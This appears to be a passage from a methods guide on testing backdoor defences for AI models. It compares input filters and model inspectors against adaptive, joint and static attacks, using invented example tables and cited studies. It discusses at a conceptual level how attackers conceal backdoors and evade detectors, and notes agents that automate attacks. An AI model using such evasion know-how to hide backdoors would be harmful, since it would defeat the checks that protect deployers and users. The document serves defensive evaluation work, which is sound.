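The inspector is ahead at 100 hours but behind at 200. Its rate fell 19 points when the budget last doubled, so its true worst case is probably below 25%. The filter's rate has nearly stopped falling. For a single attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of search steps and confirming that the attack does no better. A tester can apply a similar check to the whole budget, doubling it until both curves flatten or the money runs out.

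The plot also partly addresses Athalye and colleagues' objection to limiting an attacker's computing power. A tester has to stop somewhere, but the curve shows whether the attacks were still improving at that point. Hughes and colleagues found that training their concealed backdoors roughly doubled the attacker's compute, because the training needs two models in memory at once. With a fixed compute budget, an attacker who hides a backdoor this way gets about half as many tries.

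### Reading the four-by-three table

Each team's best attack and the static attacks then run against the filter, the inspector and the two combined. All three defences have a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Attack designed against (invented figures) | Filter alone | Inspector alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (static) | 94% | 88% | 97% |
| The filter | 35% | 84% | 82% |
| The inspector | 90% | 25% | 88% |
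| Both | 48% | 41% | 55% |
| **Lowest in column** | **35%** | **25%** | **55%** |

A defence's worst case is the lowest figure in its column. The filter's is 35% and the inspector's is 25%, so the filter is the better choice if the company can run only one. A test that ran only the attack on the filter would have put the inspector 49 points ahead.

The combined defence does slightly worse than the inspector alone against the attack on the filter. This can happen because two detectors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, could together reach nearly 10%. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each detector needs a stricter threshold. The previous section's lower limit for a combined defence assumed that the thresholds stayed the same.

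### Why the combined defence must face a joint attack

Without the fourth row, the combined defence would appear to stop at least 82% of attacks. The joint attack lowers that to 55%, so adding the inspector to the filter improves the company's worst case by 20 points, not 47. This attack matters only because it does moderately well against both defences. Nobody who tested them separately would have picked it, because it does worse against each defence than the attack designed for that defence.

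There is a precedent in work on adversarial examples. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors for CIFAR-10 photographs. One was a classifier that examined the images, much like an input filter. The other two examined the model's activations, one in its inner layers and one in its last hidden layer. The researchers made adversarial examples to evade each detector, then measured how often the same examples evaded the others.

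| Examples designed to evade (images, CIFAR-10) | Evaded the image detector | Evaded the inner-layer detector | Evaded the last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| The inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| The last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Examples made to attack the last-layer detector evaded it every time but evaded the image detector only 21% of the time. A tester who ran only this attack would have thought the image detector far stronger, although a direct attack on it also succeeded every time.

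He and colleagues then treated an image as adversarial if any of the three detectors flagged it, and attacked all three at once. The attack succeeded with changes that were still too small to see, although the average distortion was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for an attack on an undefended model.

A combination of defences can be weaker than one of its parts. He and colleagues also tested feature squeezing, which compares a model's answers for an image with its answers for two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. On CIFAR-10, evading the full comparison took an average distortion of 0.60, while fooling a classifier that saw only the reduced-colour copy took 0.95. Athalye and colleagues cite this work to support the view that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

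A joint backdoor attack could be harder because these detectors were all weak and because a backdoor, unlike an adversarial example, has to survive training. There is limited evidence on whether hiding a backdoor in one place exposes it in another, which is a good reason to run the joint attack instead of assuming its result.

### The best single attack and the best attack per example

The table uses the lowest detection rate of any single attack. For adversarial examples, Athalye and colleagues recommend the stricter method of choosing the most successful attack separately for each image and then averaging. The difference can be large, as in this invented case with two attacks and five inputs.

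| Input (invented results) | Attack X | Attack Y | Better attack for this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evades | Detected | Evades |
| 2 | Evades | Evades | Evades |
| 3 | Evades | Detected | Evades |
| 4 | Detected | Evades | Evades |
| 5 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| **Detection rate** | **40%** | **60%** | **20%** |

The best single attack is X, with a detection rate of 40%. An attacker who can choose between X and Y for each input faces a rate of only 20%. If D(a, x) is 1 when the defence detects attack a on input x and 0 otherwise, the two figures are

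best single attack = min_a mean_x D(a, x)

best attack per example = mean_x min_a D(a, x)

Taking the strongest attack on each example gives each defence one figure, which can never be higher than its figure under any single attack. Carlini and colleagues add that this prevents the unhelpful conclusion that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y.

A backdoor attacker can't always choose a different attack for each input. Someone who plants two triggers in one model can pick between them every time, so the per-example figure is fair. But if X and Y are separate models, the attacker has to commit to one before handing it over, and combining their results input by input would assume a choice the attacker doesn't have.

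For inspectors, the natural unit is the situation the attacker faces before release, such as the task and the type of trigger. The earlier averages for Yan and colleagues' hate-speech models used this unit, since the attacker chose the most evasive training intensity separately for each trigger. A published table should give both figures whenever the attacker could make that choice.

### Whether to keep the static row

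Carlini and colleagues would give the first row of the table little weight. They think a defence needs to pass tests against non-adaptive attacks, but they call such tests "of very limited utility" and see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

Hughes and colleagues call their own backdoors unrealistic in many ways but still a useful baseline, because a defence that fails against them will probably fail against more sophisticated ones. Abad and colleagues question this reasoning, warning that a defence can succeed against hard attacks and still fail against easy ones. They recommend testing with simple attacks as well as adaptive ones.

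Their example is the failure of compatibility clustering against BadNets on CIFAR-100. This is a weak example because the method did badly in general. Across all their attacks, average ASR with this defence ranged from 56% at the lowest poisoning rate to 95% at the highest. A convincing case would need a defence that stops the harder attack and misses the easier one. PICCOLO comes closer, since stronger training made word triggers in film reviews much easier for it to catch than default training did.

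Hughes and colleagues say only that failure is likely to carry over, so a few exceptions don't refute them. The question hardly matters for a worst-case ranking, because a defence that stops 10% of static attacks has a worst case of 10% or lower, however well it does against adaptive ones. It matters only to people who would skip the static row because a defence has already done well against adaptive attacks, and PICCOLO's result suggests that they shouldn't skip it.

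The row of off-the-shelf attacks also takes little work, since those attacks already exist, and it helps check whether the adaptive attacks are strong enough. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to confirm that adaptive attacks beat all others. If an off-the-shelf attack does better against the inspector than the inspector team's best attack, the team probably has more work to do.

### One revision, then another attack

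A fair test should let developers fix a defence after seeing how an attack beat it, since the failure may come from a detail that takes an afternoon to repair. But the repaired defence needs to be tested against a new adaptive attack. Suppose the company's filter stopped 35% of triggered inputs under the strongest attack, and a revised version stops 80% under the same attack. The team attacking the filter then studies the revision, tries again and brings the rate down to 40%. Against adaptive attacks, the revision improved the filter by five percentage points, rather than the 45 measured with the old attack.

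Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data, which is no longer a fair test once developers have tuned on it. Each side should therefore get the same time to revise, keep the 5% false-alarm rate and freeze its defence again. The three attacking teams then get a new budget. The earlier attacks should run again too, because a repair can reopen an old weakness.

More rounds would give better evidence, but the protocol stops at one to limit the work required. The essential requirements are that both sides get the same number of revisions and that the test ends with an attack.

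### Publishing all twelve results

A paper that introduces an inspector could report only the second row, and every figure would still be accurate. Publishing every cell makes that selection visible. It also lets readers with different needs, such as a company that can't inspect the model, find the results that apply to them.

The table has only twelve cells, and each adaptive row holds one team's best attack. This is consistent with the advice of Carlini and colleagues, who prefer a short list of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a huge table of similar ones. The failed attempts and weaker variants can go in a public repository with the code, settings and models.

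Releasing working code saves later testers a lot of time. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 study of nine defences, rebuilding the defences took five times longer than attacking them.

Each cell also needs repeated runs. Abad and colleagues ran the same BadNets attack ten times against each of their defences on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. With a single run, two of those defences could easily have been ranked in the wrong order, so Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results along with the average.

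### Equal effort does not guarantee equal strength

Two teams with the same budget may still produce attacks of unequal quality. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. If they are right, the result depends on who is on each team, and a more skilled attacker on one side would bias the comparison much as a one-sided test does.

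Some of this is fixable. Each team can attack both defences, with half the teams starting on the filter and half on the inspector, so that individual skill affects both scores. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying any new attack on a deliberately broken model to confirm that the attack works at all. A matched test could include a version of each defence with a known flaw. If a team can't beat the flawed inspector, its failure against the real one is weak evidence that the real one is robust.

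Automated attacks have also improved since 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to break published defences against adversarial examples in images, along with simplified defences from a teaching course. In the later conference version, the strongest group of agents broke 87% of the teaching exercises but only 37% of the defences in real research code. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working under a fixed compute budget designed new algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* argues that such automated attacks should be the minimum standard for testing a defence.

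An automated attacker is useful for a matched test because the same agent can attack both sides with the same budget, without getting tired or preferring one kind of problem. But its results may reflect the imbalance in the literature. The agents in *Claudini* did much worse when they started without the paper's library of earlier attacks, and most of their progress came from recombining and tuning those attacks. If researchers have published many ways to evade one family of defences and few ways to evade the other, the agent will start with better material on one side.

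Both projects also studied attacks on finished models, where an agent gets feedback fairly quickly, but many backdoor attacks need a new training run to test each idea. For now, it probably makes sense to give both sides the same agent as a minimum and let human teams improve on its results.

A matched test removes the known differences in knowledge, access and budget between the two attacks, but it can't prove that they were equally strong. The effort curves give some indication of what differences remain.

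### Filters and inspectors work at different times

An inspector usually runs once, before anyone uses the model, while a filter runs on every input, so some people might consider a direct comparison meaningless. The two defences may also face different attackers, since the person who plants a backdoor isn't necessarily the one who later sends the trigger.

The timing does change what a detection rate means. Suppose an inspector and a filter both stop 80% of triggered inputs. The inspector rejects 80% of backdoored models, and in the other 20% every working trigger gets through for as long as the model is in use. An attacker who sends five triggered inputs has a 67% chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the filter's errors are independent. But the filter will almost certainly detect at least one of the five, and the company could then withdraw the model.

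Whether an input filter or a model inspector is better depends on whether one success is enough for the attacker and whether one alarm is enough for the defender. Errors may also not be independent across attempts. ONION misses nearly all syntactic triggers for the same reason, so sending more of them would rarely set off an alarm. To account for this, a tester can report the simple detection rate along with the chance of at least one success and the chance of at least one alarm over a realistic number of attempts.

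The objection is stronger when a defender can use only one of the two defences. A customer who rents a model on someone else's server can't inspect its weights, so they have no choice to make. The matched test is for defenders who could use either defence, such as the company in the example, and must decide where to spend their money. Their attacker is whoever supplied the model, and the supplier can prepare for both defences in advance.

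### The cost, and a smaller version

The full protocol needs about 2,800 models. Each of the three teams makes 20 scored attempts with 20 models per attempt, so the first round needs 1,200 backdoored models. The second round, after the revision, needs another 1,200. The rest are about 100 models with static attacks and 300 clean ones. The experiments by Abad and colleagues give a rough idea of the computing time. They completed 2,798 runs in a little over 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half per run, not counting preparation and failed runs. Large language models would take far more computing time than their image classifiers.

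Teams can reduce the compute this protocol needs. The same backdoored models serve all three columns, so twelve cells need only four sets of models. ONION doesn't use the suspect model to score a sentence, so the filter team can do most of its work on text alone. Teams can also try each idea on two or three models and train the full 20 only for promising ideas.

A tester who still can't run the full version could keep three rows (the static attacks, the attack on the filter and the attack on the inspector) and two columns (the filter and the inspector), using one dataset and no revision. The test is still matched as long as both teams have equal budgets and every attack meets the minimums.

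| Part left out | What the smaller test can no longer show |
|---|---|
| Joint attack and combined defence | Whether running both defences is worth the extra cost |
| Revision and second attack | Whether a simple repair would change the ranking |
| Other datasets and models | Whether the ranking holds elsewhere |
| Most of the scored attempts | How far below the measured rates the worst cases lie |

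The combined defence has to be tested against the joint attack, because otherwise it would face only attacks designed for one of its parts. Small samples also limit the conclusions. If an inspector catches 10 of 20 backdoored models, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. A test of that size can detect a drop from 90% to 10%, but it can't distinguish two defences that are 10 points apart.

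If the budget is even smaller, evaluators should choose which cells to test based on the decision the results will inform. A company that will buy only one defence needs results for the filter and the inspector, each against the attack aimed at it. A company that already runs both should spend its whole budget on testing the combined defence against the joint attack.
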